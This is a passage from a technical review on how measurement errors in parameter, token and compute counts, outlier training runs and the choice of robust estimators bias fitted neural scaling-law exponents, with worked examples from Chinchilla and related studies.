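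This defence of OLS applies to filling a gap in a table of published models whose compute outsiders have estimated, but rarely to extrapolation. A developer planning a run 1,000 times larger than any in the data chooses its compute directly, so there is no reason to expect the true compute to be closer to the middle of the old runs than the planned value. In the example with errors of 0.5 decades and a known floor, the uncorrected line would predict a loss that a run with less than a third of the planned compute would actually reach.

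## Are recorded parameter, token and compute counts wrong enough to matter?

Random errors of 20% or 30% in the recorded scale barely change an exponent, while errors of a factor of ten can cut it by a third. The size of the error depends mostly on who recorded the scale. Researchers who train their own series of models know the size and length of every run exactly because they chose them, but those who collect published models from many developers often have to guess.

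### Counts in a planned ladder

A model's architecture fixes its parameter count, and its token count is the number of tokens per training step multiplied by the number of steps. Random error in both is therefore close to zero. Porian and colleagues compared a simple formula for the parameter count N, which includes only the large weight matrices, with the exact number of trainable parameters in 16 models. The formula's counts were 0.04% to 0.08% too low.

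Two software faults made some of Porian's runs reuse text, up to ten times in the tuning runs and up to four times in the larger runs on OpenWebText2. The recorded D was still the number of tokens processed, but it overstated the number of distinct tokens. The researchers expected little effect and confirmed that their main runs on RefinedWeb repeated no text. They suspect that repeated text explains why DeepSeek found that the best model size grew faster with compute on OpenWebText2 (an exponent of 0.578) than their own runs showed (0.518).

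The remaining differences arise because people disagree about which parameters to include. The Chinchilla paper lists 50 models with their dimensions and parameter counts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* recalculated the counts with a standard formula that includes one embedding table, plus four attention matrices and two feed-forward matrices in each layer. The formula matched none of the 50 published counts, and its results were 7.4% lower on average and 15.2% lower at most. A formula with five attention matrices per layer reproduced 44 of the 50 and cut the largest gap to 8.7%.

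The three sets of counts gave nearly the same law. None of the five fitted constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio fell by about 0.6 for each tenfold increase in compute under the standard formula and by about 1.2 under the published counts, but both trends are small relative to their uncertainty. This agreement is expected because most of the discrepancy between the counts is a nearly constant factor. In a typical layer of width d, the four attention matrices hold 4d² parameters and the two feed-forward matrices hold 8d², so a fifth attention matrix adds about 8% at any model size.

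### Four deliberate distortions

The same researchers then distorted the standard-formula counts on purpose, well beyond any likely counting mistake, and refitted the Chinchilla law each time.

Multiplying every count by a constant c, from 0.001 to 1,000, changed A but did not change α. The best number of tokens per parameter is roughly proportional to 1/c, but its trend with compute does not depend on c. The calculation failed only at the two smallest values of c.

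Adding a constant to the parameter counts distorted the fit much more. Subtracting 40 million leaves the smallest model, which has 42 million parameters, with about a twentieth of its true size, but changes the largest, which has 15 billion, by only 0.3%. The recorded sizes then span a much wider range than the true ones, so the loss appears to fall more slowly with size. As the constant went from −40 million to +40 million, the fitted α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and the floor rose from 1.57 to 1.90. The data term showed no trend. Under the Chinchilla law, the best ratio of tokens to parameters grows with compute as C^((α−β)/(α+β)). With β at its refitted value of 0.366, an α of 0.481 raises the ratio by 37% for each tenfold increase in compute, and an α of 0.199 halves it.

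A bias that depends on scale can be written as

Ñ = μ·(N/μ)^s

where Ñ is the recorded count and μ is the geometric mean of the true counts. When s is above 1, small models look smaller than they are and large models look larger. Taking logarithms shows that ln Ñ is s·ln N plus a constant, so the fitted exponent should be α/s. The refits followed 0.347/s almost perfectly as s went from 0.32 to 3.16. Even a modest bias matters here. With s = 1.1, the Chinchilla ladder's 350-fold range of sizes looks 1.8 times wider than it is, and α comes out 9% too low.

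The last distortion multiplied each model's count by a random factor e^δ, where δ is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. As σ rose, the confidence intervals widened, the floor fell, and α fell roughly in proportion to ln σ. At σ = 3.16, a typical error of a factor of 24, the fit could hardly determine A or α. The noise also raised the estimated tokens-per-parameter ratio and widened its interval about tenfold.

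This is classical error, so the attenuation factor λ should roughly describe the fall in α. Across the 50 models, the variance of ln N is about 2.5, which gives these values:

| σ | Typical error | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 16% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | factor of 1.6 | 0.91 |
| 1 | factor of 2.7 | 0.71 |
| 3.16 | factor of 24 | 0.20 |

As ln σ increases, λ stays flat and then falls almost linearly, which is consistent with the trend in the refits. The falling floor also matches the many-run example, where random error in scale lowered both the floor and the exponent. Random 16% errors in Chinchilla's counts would therefore lower α by about 1%, or somewhat more because the fit must also estimate the floor.

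### Which parameters to count

The disputes that matter most are about the embedding table and the output layer, which turns the model's final vector into a score for every possible next token. Each is a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry and one column per unit of width d, so its size grows in proportion to d. The rest of the model grows as roughly d³ when depth keeps pace with width. The two matrices' share of the parameters therefore shrinks from most of a tiny model to almost none of a large one. Among the Chinchilla models, the embedding table accounts for 39% of the parameters in the smallest and 1% in the largest.

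Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, relate the total count N to the count without embeddings, N′, by

N = N′ + ω·N′^(1/3)

where ω is a constant that they fitted to the Chinchilla models. If f is the embeddings' share of all parameters, differentiating gives

d ln N / d ln N′ = 1 − 2f/3

If the parameter count N′ leaves out embeddings, which make up a fraction f of all parameters, the exponent measured against N′ is α(1 − 2f/3). When half the parameters are embeddings, the exponent is a third lower than α. Leaving out embeddings has the same effect as the scale-dependent bias with s above 1, except that the bias fades as models grow.

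Kaplan's group left embeddings out of its parameter counts and trained many small models. After adjusting for batch size, it found that the best model size grows with training compute C as C^0.73, whereas Hoffmann's group found C^0.50. To see how much of the gap came from counting, Pearce and Song generated artificial learning curves from the refitted Chinchilla law for 20 models, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. When they counted only non-embedding parameters, the exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with the constants that Hoffmann's group published. The relationship isn't really a power law, because the local exponent in their formula is about 0.76 for the smallest models, 0.85 near 10 million parameters and 0.51 for very large ones.

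Pearce and Song also trained five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. Their formula implies that embeddings make up at least 87% of the parameters in models this small, so the error in this test is near its largest.

Porian and colleagues, who trained larger models, found that counting mattered less than Pearce and Song did. Leaving out the output layer understated the size of their smallest model by 94% and their largest by 8%. Including it reduced the exponent for the best model size from 0.864 to 0.699 on OpenWebText2 and from 0.835 to 0.706 on RefinedWeb, which is less than half of the total drop to about 0.5. The rest came from shortening the warm-up period, in which the learning rate rises, and from tuning the optimiser for each model size. The two studies differ partly because Porian's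 group started from Kaplan's unadjusted exponent of 0.88, while Pearce and Song started from the adjusted 0.73.

The clearest comparison comes from one set of runs counted in three ways. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, Saunders, Ren and He (2026) trained models whose units send all-or-nothing signals, as neurons do, at four compute budgets from 3 × 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP.

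| Parameters counted | Exponent for best model size | Best tokens per parameter, smallest budget | Best tokens per parameter, largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither vocabulary matrix | 0.75 | 25.1 | 4.7 |
| Output layer only | 0.62 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| Both matrices | 0.56 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

The straight-line fits had an R² of about 0.996 under all three definitions, so R² can't be used to choose among them. Changing the random seed changed the exponent by less than 0.01, about a twentieth of the gap between the highest and lowest exponents. The ratios nearly agree at the largest budget, as expected when the vocabulary matrices are a small part of the model.

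*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* restates the earlier disputes as changes in α. In its figures, counting Porian's output layer raises α by 0.080 (from 0.072 to 0.152), and counting the embeddings in Pearce and Song's comparison raises it by 0.231 (from 0.135 to 0.366). Neither Porian's paper nor Pearce and Song's reports α for these comparisons. The figures match the α you get from a = β/(α+β), where a is the exponent for the best model size and β is held at 0.366. This calculation treats the best-size curve as an exact power law, so the shifts are rough, but they are as large as those from the added constant.

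Some omissions matter much less. The formula C ≈ 6ND leaves out the attention operations that compare tokens with one another. Porian and colleagues found that including them raised the effective size of their models by 10% to 21%. Because this increase is close to a constant factor, the exponents hardly changed, although the predicted best model size at Chinchilla's compute rose by about 16 billion parameters.

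Miscounting can also hide the floor. Pearce and Song generated artificial losses from a law with a floor. For small models, these losses lay close to a straight line when plotted against non-embedding compute on logarithmic axes, and a power law without a floor fitted them well, with an exponent of 0.07. Undercounting the compute of small runs stretches the steep part of the curve sideways, removing the bend that a fit needs to locate the floor.

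Whether the parameter count N includes the embeddings hardly matters for a large model, but it does matter when someone fits the scaling exponent to small runs and extrapolates it. Suppose the refitted Chinchilla law is true, and a developer starts from the right model size at one budget and scales it up to 10,000 times the compute, using an exponent of 0.74 instead of 0.51. The model would be about eight times too large, and a run with the best split between parameters and tokens could reach the same loss with roughly a quarter of the compute.

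### How outsiders estimate compute

Developers of commercial models often don't publish how much compute they used, so anyone comparing models across companies needs estimates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of notable AI models, describes several ways to make them. When a developer reports the compute, Epoch AI copies the figure. Otherwise it prefers to count operations from the architecture and the training data. For a language model, this gives 6ND multiplied by the number of passes over the data. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so Epoch AI counts only the active parameters.

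If those details are missing, Epoch AI estimates compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and the utilisation rate (the fraction of peak speed that the run achieved). Large runs typically reach 30% to 50%. For example, OpenAI reported that training iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took about 2,500 days of computing on one V100, an Nvidia chip. Epoch AI assumed a number format that allows 125 trillion operations per second and a utilisation rate of 30%, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. At 50%, the figure would be 1.35 × 10^22. Other assumptions can matter more. The paper on MedBERT, a medical language model, does not report the number format or whether training used the chip's tensor cores (circuits specialised for matrix arithmetic), which could change the estimate by a factor of four.

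The last resort for estimating a model's compute is to infer it from test scores. Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the compute of other models from their scores.

Each entry has a confidence label with a stated 90% range. If the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, dividing the half-width of the range by 1.645 gives a standard error. The table shows how much the estimate of a true exponent of 0.15 would shrink if all the error were classical, the floor were known and there were many models at five evenly spaced levels of compute.

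| Label | Stated range | Standard error (decades) | Fitted exponent, compute spans four decades | Fitted exponent, compute spans two decades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | 0.29 | 0.144 | 0.128 |
| Likely | within 10× | 0.61 | 0.127 | 0.086 |
| Speculative | within 31× | 0.91 | 0.106 | 0.057 |

These figures probably overstate the problem. The label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute may be more certain than the label. The Confident group also includes figures that developers reported directly, which are unlikely to be far wrong. But many of the most important models have weak estimates. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as its example of a Speculative entry, because the estimate depends on second-hand reports about hardware and training time.

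*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single capability scale and relates their scores to the logarithm of training compute, to measure how quickly algorithms improve. Attenuation of the fitted slope would understate the effect of compute and so credit too much of the progress to algorithms. Fitting all models together biases the estimate the other way, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms. Fitting within one family of models reduces this second bias but narrows the range of compute, which makes attenuation worse.

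### Classical or Berkson error?

Error in a recorded count shrinks the fitted exponent if the recorded value scatters around the true one (classical error), but not if the true value scatters around the recorded one (Berkson error). Public compute estimates contain both kinds.

A hardware estimate with a known number of chip-days has mostly Berkson error, meaning that the truth scatters around the record. This holds if utilisation is unrelated to the recorded compute, because the true compute is the recorded figure times the ratio of true to assumed utilisation. A leaked or rumoured number of chips is closer to classical error, because the rumour scatters around the truth. An analyst's best guess can have either kind of error. An analyst who discounts an extreme rumour because similar models used less compute moves the record towards typical values, and if they do this well, the remaining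 error is Berkson. Taken literally, Epoch AI's ranges also describe Berkson error, since they give the chance that the truth lies within some distance of the record.

The database has a field for the estimation method, but the confidence labels don't separate classical from Berkson error, and treating all the error as classical would overcorrect the exponent. Suppose the base-10 logarithm of true compute has a variance of 2, every model has an error in the Likely range, and half the error variance is Berkson. A true exponent of 0.15 would then be estimated as 0.136 without a correction. Dividing by the λ that the full stated error implies gives 0.167, which turns a 9% underestimate into an 11% overestimate.

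When compute is inferred from test scores, its error is correlated with the error in performance, because a model with unusually efficient algorithms scores well and so gets too high a compute estimate. The inferred points also lie on the curve used to estimate them, so including them makes any later fit of scores against compute look better than it is. Epoch AI advises leaving these estimates out of such analyses.

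Errors shared across models have the same effects as the deliberate distortions. If Epoch AI assumed too high a utilisation for every model, all the estimates would be too high by the same factor, and only the height of the curve would change. If true utilisation fell from 50% to 30% over four decades of compute while the estimates assumed a single value, the recorded range would be about 0.2 decades too wide and the exponent about 5% too low.

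### Which errors a correction can fix

Correcting counting errors in a planned ladder of model sizes requires a recount, which can be done from the architecture alone. Errors-in-variables methods would miss these errors because they rely on scatter, and a consistent miscount produces almost none. The runs of Saunders and colleagues have an R² of 0.996, so Deming regression could raise their exponents by at most 0.4%, whatever error ratio the analyst assumed, whereas changing the definition of N changed the exponent by a third.

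A correction for classical error in public compute estimates can help if someone measures the error's variance. The best evidence would come from models whose developers disclosed their compute after outsiders had estimated it. These models would also help show which type of error is present. If regressing the logarithm of true compute on the logarithm of the estimate gives a slope near 1, the error is Berkson and the exponent needs no correction. If regressing the log estimate on log true compute gives a slope near 1, the error is classical. When the errors are small relative to the range of compute, both slopes will be near 1 and the type of error hardly matters. For this evidence to apply to undisclosed models, they would have to resemble the disclosed ones, which is doubtful for recent commercial systems.

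Missing records are harder to deal with. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited 62 selected systems released up to August 2026. All 35 systems with downloadable weights had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed systems had none, including every closed 2026 release in the sample. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon (the length of task a system can complete half the time) measured by the organisation METR. The sample is not complete, but the pattern is too strong to treat as chance. Costa argues that disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the weights are public, so the missing systems probably differ from the recorded ones. Neither λ nor a more elaborate errors-in-variables method can adjust for this difference.

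## How do robust estimators treat training runs that went wrong?

A training run can finish with a loss far from the fitted curve because training became unstable, the learning rate was wrong or the run stopped too early, even if its parameter and token counts are accurate. Under least squares, a few such runs can determine the fitted law. Robust estimators limit how much a minority of runs can change the fit.

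### The Huber loss and its threshold

The usual robust criterion in this field is the Huber loss, which Peter Huber introduced in 1964 and the Chinchilla recipe uses. It squares errors up to a threshold δ and counts larger ones only in proportion to their size. A run's pull on the curve is the slope of the criterion at that run's error. For an error z in the log loss, the pull equals z up to the threshold and stays at δ beyond it. The table gives the pull of four runs relative to a run that misses the curve by 1%.

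| Size of the miss | Squared error | Huber, δ = 0.05 | Huber, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 40% | 40 | 5 | 1 |

With δ = 0.001, the value in the Chinchilla recipe, almost every run has the same influence on the fit. The losses that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered from the colours in DeepMind's figure are too imprecise to show differences that small. Rounding to the nearest colour causes errors of up to 0.18%, and about 44% of these errors exceed δ on their own.

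Their likelihood test shows how far the runs are from the curve. It turns the Huber loss into a probability distribution of adjustable width, which at such a small δ is almost exactly a Laplace distribution. For n runs with an average absolute error m, the maximum log-likelihood is −n[1 + ln(2m)]. The refit's log-likelihood of 880 for 240 runs implies that m is about 0.0047, nearly five times δ. If the errors follow this distribution, about four runs in five lie more than δ from the curve.

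The Chinchilla fit is therefore close to least absolute deviations, which minimises the sum of the absolute errors. For a single list of numbers, it gives the median, while least squares gives the mean. To reach the same precision as least squares, least absolute deviations needs about 57% more runs if the noise is normally distributed, but half as many if the noise follows the double-exponential distribution.

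The Huber loss with a threshold of 1.345 times the noise's standard deviation keeps 95% of the precision of least squares under normal noise, while limiting the influence of large errors. A common way to estimate that standard deviation is to multiply the median absolute error by 1.48, because outliers have little effect on the median. For the 240 Chinchilla runs, this rule would give a threshold of about 0.0065.

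Bryant and Liu use the Huber loss with δ = 0.05 for every law they compare. They chose it because small absolute errors near the highest possible loss can produce very large errors in the logarithm. On the Chinchilla runs, this 5% threshold is about ten times the average error, so the criterion is least squares for nearly all runs, and only the extreme ones exceed the threshold.

### What happens when δ changes

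Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models*, fitted a Chinchilla-type law to models that can produce an output at several depths. They found that Huber thresholds (δ) above 0.001 overfitted the low-compute runs and predicted larger held-out runs poorly, while thresholds below 0.001 hardly changed the predictions. The first result makes sense because a larger δ gives more influence to runs with large errors, which in DeepMind's data were mostly small runs. The second makes sense because the criterion is already close to least absolute deviations below 0.001, so lowering δ further only multiplies it by a constant. A run that misses by 40% still has as much influence on the fit as one that misses by 1%, so Song and colleagues are wrong to write that the Huber loss effectively ignores runs with loss spikes.

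*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) reports a sweep of the threshold δ from 0.01 down to 0.000001, with 0.001 giving the best R². This is weak evidence for 0.001, since R² measures squared error and so favours larger thresholds. The smallest thresholds could also make a search program with default tolerances stop early. If the fit misses each of 21 runs by 1%, the criterion summed over the runs at δ = 0.000001 is about 2 × 10^−7, some 45 times smaller than the averaged criterion that made DeepMind's search stop early.

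Choshen and colleagues fitted their scaling laws with squared error, then repeated the analysis with the Huber loss and found the same trends regarding which checkpoints to include and how many models to train. This doesn't show that the two criteria give the same exponents, and a 1% difference in a forecast would be hard to see when the study's best forecasts typically missed by about 4%. Czech's group did get different data exponents when it changed the criterion on one set of Chinchilla runs.

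### Leverage

The Huber loss limits the effect of a large error in the loss, but a run's influence also depends on its inputs. For a straight line fitted by OLS, run j's weight in the prediction at its own scale is

h_j = 1/n + (u_j − ū)² / Σ(u_k − ū)²

which is the earlier leverage formula with the target placed at the run itself. An error in run j moves the line towards it, so only a fraction 1 − h_j of the error remains visible as a residual.

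Suppose four runs have scales of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and a fifth has a scale of 1,000,000. The floor is known, the true exponent is 0.15, and the only error is in the fifth run, whose reducible loss is 20% too high. Its leverage is 0.81. OLS gives an exponent of 0.137 and leaves the fifth run only about 3.5% above the line, so its residual gives little sign of the error.

Least absolute deviations does worse, with an exponent of 0.134. Its line passes through the bad run and the run at 10, and misses the other three by about 4%, 4% and 8%. This line has a lower sum of absolute errors than the true one because tilting it removes a large error at the far end and adds only small errors among the runs that are close together. A Huber fit with a very small δ does the same. If the five runs had been evenly spaced from 1 to 10,000, least absolute deviations would have recovered the right exponent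 however wrong the largest run was.

An extreme run has high leverage, but if it lies on the true curve, it provides more information about the exponent than any other run. It is therefore risky to look for bad runs by leaving each one out and predicting it from the rest. Leaving a run out multiplies its residual by 1/(1 − h_j), which is 5.3 for the fifth run above, so a good run can be hard to predict only because it is far from the others. That may be why this approach failed for Choshen and colleagues.

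### Estimators that can ignore a run

Statisticians compare robust methods by their breakdown point, which is the largest share of the data that can be arbitrarily wrong without moving the estimate arbitrarily far. For OLS it is zero, since one bad run can move the estimate as far as you like. Least absolute deviations and the Huber loss can handle many runs with wrong loss values if the inputs are well spread, but their breakdown point is also zero when the inputs can be arbitrarily wrong too.

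**Least trimmed squares** minimises the sum of the m smallest squared errors, where the analyst chooses m, and ignores the other runs. A common procedure fits the law to a few random runs, keeps the m runs closest to that curve, refits, and repeats until the set stops changing. It then starts again from other random runs, because a start that includes a bad run may settle on the wrong set. For a law with five constants, 17 starts give a 99% chance that at least one has no bad runs if a quarter of all runs are bad. If half are bad, the same chance requires 145 starts. When m is about half the runs, the breakdown point is close to 50%, but under normal noise the estimate is only about 7% as efficient as OLS. Analysts therefore usually follow it with an ordinary fit to the runs near the trimmed curve.

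Tukey's biweight gives a run whose residual is z standard deviations a pull of z(1 − (z/c)²)² on the fit, up to a cutoff c, and no pull beyond it. A cutoff of 4.685 keeps 95% of the precision of OLS under normal noise. The method can have several solutions, so the result depends on the starting curve. In the five-run example, starting from the line of least absolute deviations gives an exponent of about 0.136, because that line passes through the bad run, which therefore gets full weight. Starting from a least trimmed squares fit gives 0.15.

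**The Theil–Sen estimator** calculates the slope between every pair of runs and takes the median. In the example, six of the ten slopes are exactly −0.15, so the median gives the right exponent. A bad run affects only the pairs that include it, however extreme it is, and the breakdown point is about 29%. For 240 runs, the method calculates 28,680 slopes, which takes little compute, but it fits only a straight line, so the floor must be known. The equivalent for the Chinchilla law would solve for five constants from every set of five runs, and 240 runs contain about 6.4 billion such sets.

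**Student-t errors** replace the normal distribution in the noise model with one that makes large errors more common. A run with error z pulls on the curve in proportion to z/(νs² + z²), where s is the width of the noise and ν is a constant that sets how common large errors are. The pull rises for small errors, then falls towards zero without reaching it. The method has a likelihood, so it works in Bayesian fits and can estimate s from the runs. Like the biweight, it can have several solutions, and an extreme run can still attract the curve.

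| Method | Breakdown point when inputs can be extreme | Cost | Can it fit a floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0 | One fit | Yes |
| Huber, least absolute deviations | 0 | One search | Yes |
| Least trimmed squares | Up to about 50% | Many searches | Yes |
| Tukey's biweight | Depends on the starting curve | One search after a good start | Yes |
| Theil–Sen | About 29% | One slope per pair of runs | No |
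| Student-t errors | No general guarantee | One search, with one or two extra constants | Yes |

All of these methods assume that most of the runs follow the formula. They can find the runs that deviate from the majority, but not the cause of the deviation.

### Five runs with very little text

The Chinchilla data include a group of runs at around 10^19 FLOP in which some of the larger models have losses up to 70% higher than those of models with similar compute. The five worst have fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. At 10^19 FLOP, a ratio of 0.4 means a model with about 2 billion parameters trained on 0.8 billion tokens, whereas a ratio of 20 would mean 0.29 billion parameters and 5.8 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated their fit with these five runs included, using the same criterion. In the table, standard errors are in brackets, and the last three rows are calculated from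 the printed constants.

| | 240 runs | All 245 runs |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.817 (0.03) | 1.89 (0.044) |
| A | 482 (125) | 463 (145) |
| α | 0.348 (0.02) | 0.345 (0.018) |
| B | 2,085 (1,293) | 12,530 (61,650) |
| β | 0.366 (0.02) | 0.452 (0.054) |
| Exponent for best model size, as printed | 0.513 (0.02) | 0.512 (0.032) |
| The same exponent, from β/(α + β) | 0.513 | 0.567 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's compute | 18 | 6 |
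| Loss at 10^26 FLOP with the best split | 1.88 | 1.93 |

Adding five runs, 2% more data, raised β by more than four of its original standard errors. The Huber loss did not prevent this because the five runs have high leverage. Suppose β changes and B adjusts to keep the data term the same at 16 billion tokens, near the middle of the data. For models of 5 to 7 billion parameters, the predicted log loss then changes about 12 times as much at 245 million tokens, the fewest in the data, as at 100 billion. All five runs have losses above the original curve, so together they raise β.

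The curve still doesn't fit the five runs. Adding them lowers the log-likelihood of the best fit from 880 to 758, although five typical runs would have raised it by about 18. By the same calculation as before, the average absolute error rises from 0.47% to 0.83%, so the five runs miss the new curve by at most 18% on average. The standard errors of β and B also grow, because Besiroglu and colleagues estimated them by resampling the runs, and the number of copies of the five varies from sample to sample.

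The printed allocation exponent of 0.512, which sets how the best model size grows with compute, appears to be a mistake. Besiroglu and colleagues define it as β/(α + β), and their constants for all 245 runs give 0.567, which is 1.7 of the printed standard errors higher. They also report an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter for this fit, but the constants give that ratio only at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP, and it falls to 6 at Chinchilla's compute. The conclusion that the allocation hardly changes therefore depends on an exponent that doesn't match the fit's other constants. The main finding is safer, since DeepMind's published constants are still a significantly worse fit with the five runs included.

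If Czech's group included these five runs in its own selection of the same data, that could also explain why it found β between 0.41 and 0.46 and a best ratio of six to eight tokens per parameter. If the 240-run law is right, training Chinchilla with six tokens per parameter would waste only about 10% of the compute. The five runs matter more for the floor, which affects every large forecast.

### Faulty runs or a faulty formula?

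Barkeshli and colleagues dropped the same five runs, which they describe as apparent "outliers due to poor optimization". This is plausible, because a large model that sees so few tokens gets few parameter updates, and settings that work for a long run may work badly for a very short one. Besiroglu and colleagues call the cause unclear. The true losses may also be higher than the recovered values, since a loss 70% above the 2.9 nats expected of a well-proportioned run at 10^19 FLOP would be about 5 nats, the top of the figure's colour scale.

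But unrelated faults would probably be scattered across the data, and these five runs have the lowest ratios of tokens to parameters. The additive Chinchilla law's errors also depend on this ratio in runs that nobody suspects of being faulty. Videau and colleagues fitted several laws to the Farseer runs that used less compute and predicted 112 that used more, which they split into thirds by tokens per parameter. The Chinchilla law's average error differed strongly between the thirds and reached 3.47% in the middle one, where the allocation is close to optimal. Skaling, which has one more constant, stayed below 0.9% in every third. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each model size to the Chinchilla data without the five runs. These curves had a mean squared error of 0.8 × 10^−4, against 4.8 × 10^−4 for the Chinchilla law, but they use many more constants.

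Bryant and Liu kept all 245 runs when they fitted their own law, which levels off at the loss of uniform guessing. The levelling off can't explain the five runs, because it lowers the predicted loss at small token counts and these runs have losses that are too high. Their law fits such runs through a steep term in the number of tokens, with an exponent of 1.3. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 245 million tokens, their constants give a loss of roughly 4.6 to 5.3 nats, compared with 3.8 for the 240-run Chinchilla law and 4.1 for the 245-run version.

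The steep term is poorly determined, with a 95% interval for its exponent from 0.1 to 5.1. The term intended for overfitting hardly depends on model size in this fit, so it acts as a second, shallower power law in the amount of data. On the held-out tenth of the Chinchilla runs that used the most compute, this law had an error of 0.8%, against 2.3% for the Chinchilla law. That comparison probably exaggerates the Chinchilla law's weakness, because with δ = 0.05 the five runs influence the fit much more than typical runs. The Chinchilla law can fit them only by changing the β it uses for every other run. Comparing the two laws without the five runs would separate the effect of the formula from the effect of the outliers.

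The five losses alone can't show whether the formula is wrong or the runs were badly trained. Repeating the runs with a learning rate tuned for short training would help, because losses that stayed high after tuning would be evidence against the formula. For forecasting, there is a good case for excluding these runs either way, because a developer planning a large run won't consider training on 0.4 tokens per parameter. The exclusion rule should then be based on inputs, such as a minimum ratio of tokens to parameters, and the published law should state the range in which it applies.

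Many researchers use other rules to exclude runs. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) excludes the 80 points with the highest loss, up to a fifth of the data, before estimating the best model size at each level of compute. This biases the fit slightly, because it removes the unlucky runs near the cutoff and keeps the lucky ones. It also doesn't distinguish small models from short runs. The study of chemical language models excluded its two smallest token counts because the loss was still falling noticeably when training ended. Including those runs made the fit unstable, even with the Huber loss. Excluding runs whose loss is still falling is a better rule, because anyone can check it from the training curves without fitting a law.

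### Fitting the best runs

Because bad tuning only raises the loss, an analyst may want a curve through the best runs instead of the typical ones. *Towards Reliable Scaling Laws for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) fits the law only to runs that no other run beats on both compute and performance. This can bias the exponent when some scales have more runs than others, because the best of many runs is usually better than the best of a few. Suppose tuning scatters the reducible loss by 10% at every scale, and there are 100 runs at the smallest scale and four at the largest, which is 10,000 times larger. The best small run will then be about 25% below the typical one and the best large run about 10% below, which lowers an exponent of 0.15 to about 0.134.

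Quantile regression avoids most of this problem by fitting a curve that a chosen share τ of the points should lie below. It minimises the sum of the pinball loss, which for a point at a distance r above the curve is

max(τr, (τ − 1)r)

With τ = 0.5, the quantile loss is half the absolute error, so the Chinchilla criterion is nearly a fit to the median run. With τ = 0.98, a point above the curve adds 49 times as much to the loss as a point the same distance below it, so the fitted curve has only about 2% of the points above it. For training losses, where lower is better, the equivalent choice is τ = 0.02.

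In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the benchmark score reachable with a given amount of pretraining compute by fitting the 98th percentile (τ = 0.98) of scores from thousands of openly available post-trained models. They preferred a high quantile to the maximum because the maximum rises with the number of models, and because they could check whether about 98% of new models fall below the curve. A single suspicious model can also determine the maximum. One model based on Llama-3.2-1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%.

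Zhang and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next, for three pairs of periods up to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of 98%. Across all six benchmarks, the average coverage error was 2.2 points, against 3.6 for a constant that ignored compute, and the pinball loss was 21% lower. The frontier moved on the hard mathematics problems, where the 0.98 quantile for models with 13 billion parameters, estimated in a separate model of size and time, rose from 3% to 94% between the start and end of the data.

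These tests show that a frontier can remain stable over time, but not that it extrapolates to more compute, because Zhang and colleagues tested only within the range of compute they had used to fit the curve. The curve describes test scores, so its success doesn't carry over directly to power laws for loss. It is also robust to only a small share of outliers. If more than 2% of the models at some level of compute had trained on the test questions, their inflated scores would determine the 0.98 quantile.

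For a scaling ladder, the choice of quantile can change the curve's exponent as well as its height. Lourie's group found that good settings are much rarer for small models than for large ones, so a typical small run lies further above its best attainable loss than a typical large run does, and a curve through the typical runs is steeper than a curve through the best. The curve through the best runs is closer to what a well-tuned large run should achieve, but it relies on very little data. With 240 runs, a 0.02 quantile leaves about five below the curve, and those few largely determine the law's five constants.

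## Can a set of runs pin the exponents down at all?

Once an analyst has chosen a formula, a fitting criterion and a rule for bad runs, one set of constants fits the runs best. Other sets usually fit almost as well, and some of them give very different forecasts. A fit is near-optimal if its fitting loss (the criterion averaged over the runs) is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. Statisticians call the disagreement among near-optimal fits the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

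### Why quite different constants fit equally well

Errors in the floor and the exponent nearly cancel within the range of the data, so floors of 1.7 and 1.9 both matched the five-run ladder to within 1%. The near-optimal fits therefore form a long, thin, curved region in the space of constants, and the forecast changes steadily along it. The Chinchilla law has five constants, which can offset each other in more ways. For example, its size term can grow while its data term shrinks.

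The tolerance should depend on the number of runs. Using a Huber threshold as small as 0.001 is nearly equivalent to assuming double-exponential errors, so raising the fitting loss by a fraction f lowers the log-likelihood of n runs by about n·ln(1 + f). A 95% confidence interval for one forecast covers the forecasts from every fit whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum. This allows a fitting loss up to 21% above the minimum with 10 runs and up to 1.6% above it with 123 runs.

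### Forecasts from four real ladders

Mlodozeniec and Frei measured the disagreement on four published ladders.

| Ladder | Runs | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's models trained on DCLM, a public text dataset | 149 | 10^18 to 4 × 10^22 |
| Delphi | 81 | 3 × 10^18 to 4 × 10^20 |
| Chinchilla | 123 | 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 |
| Llama 3 | 133 | 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 |

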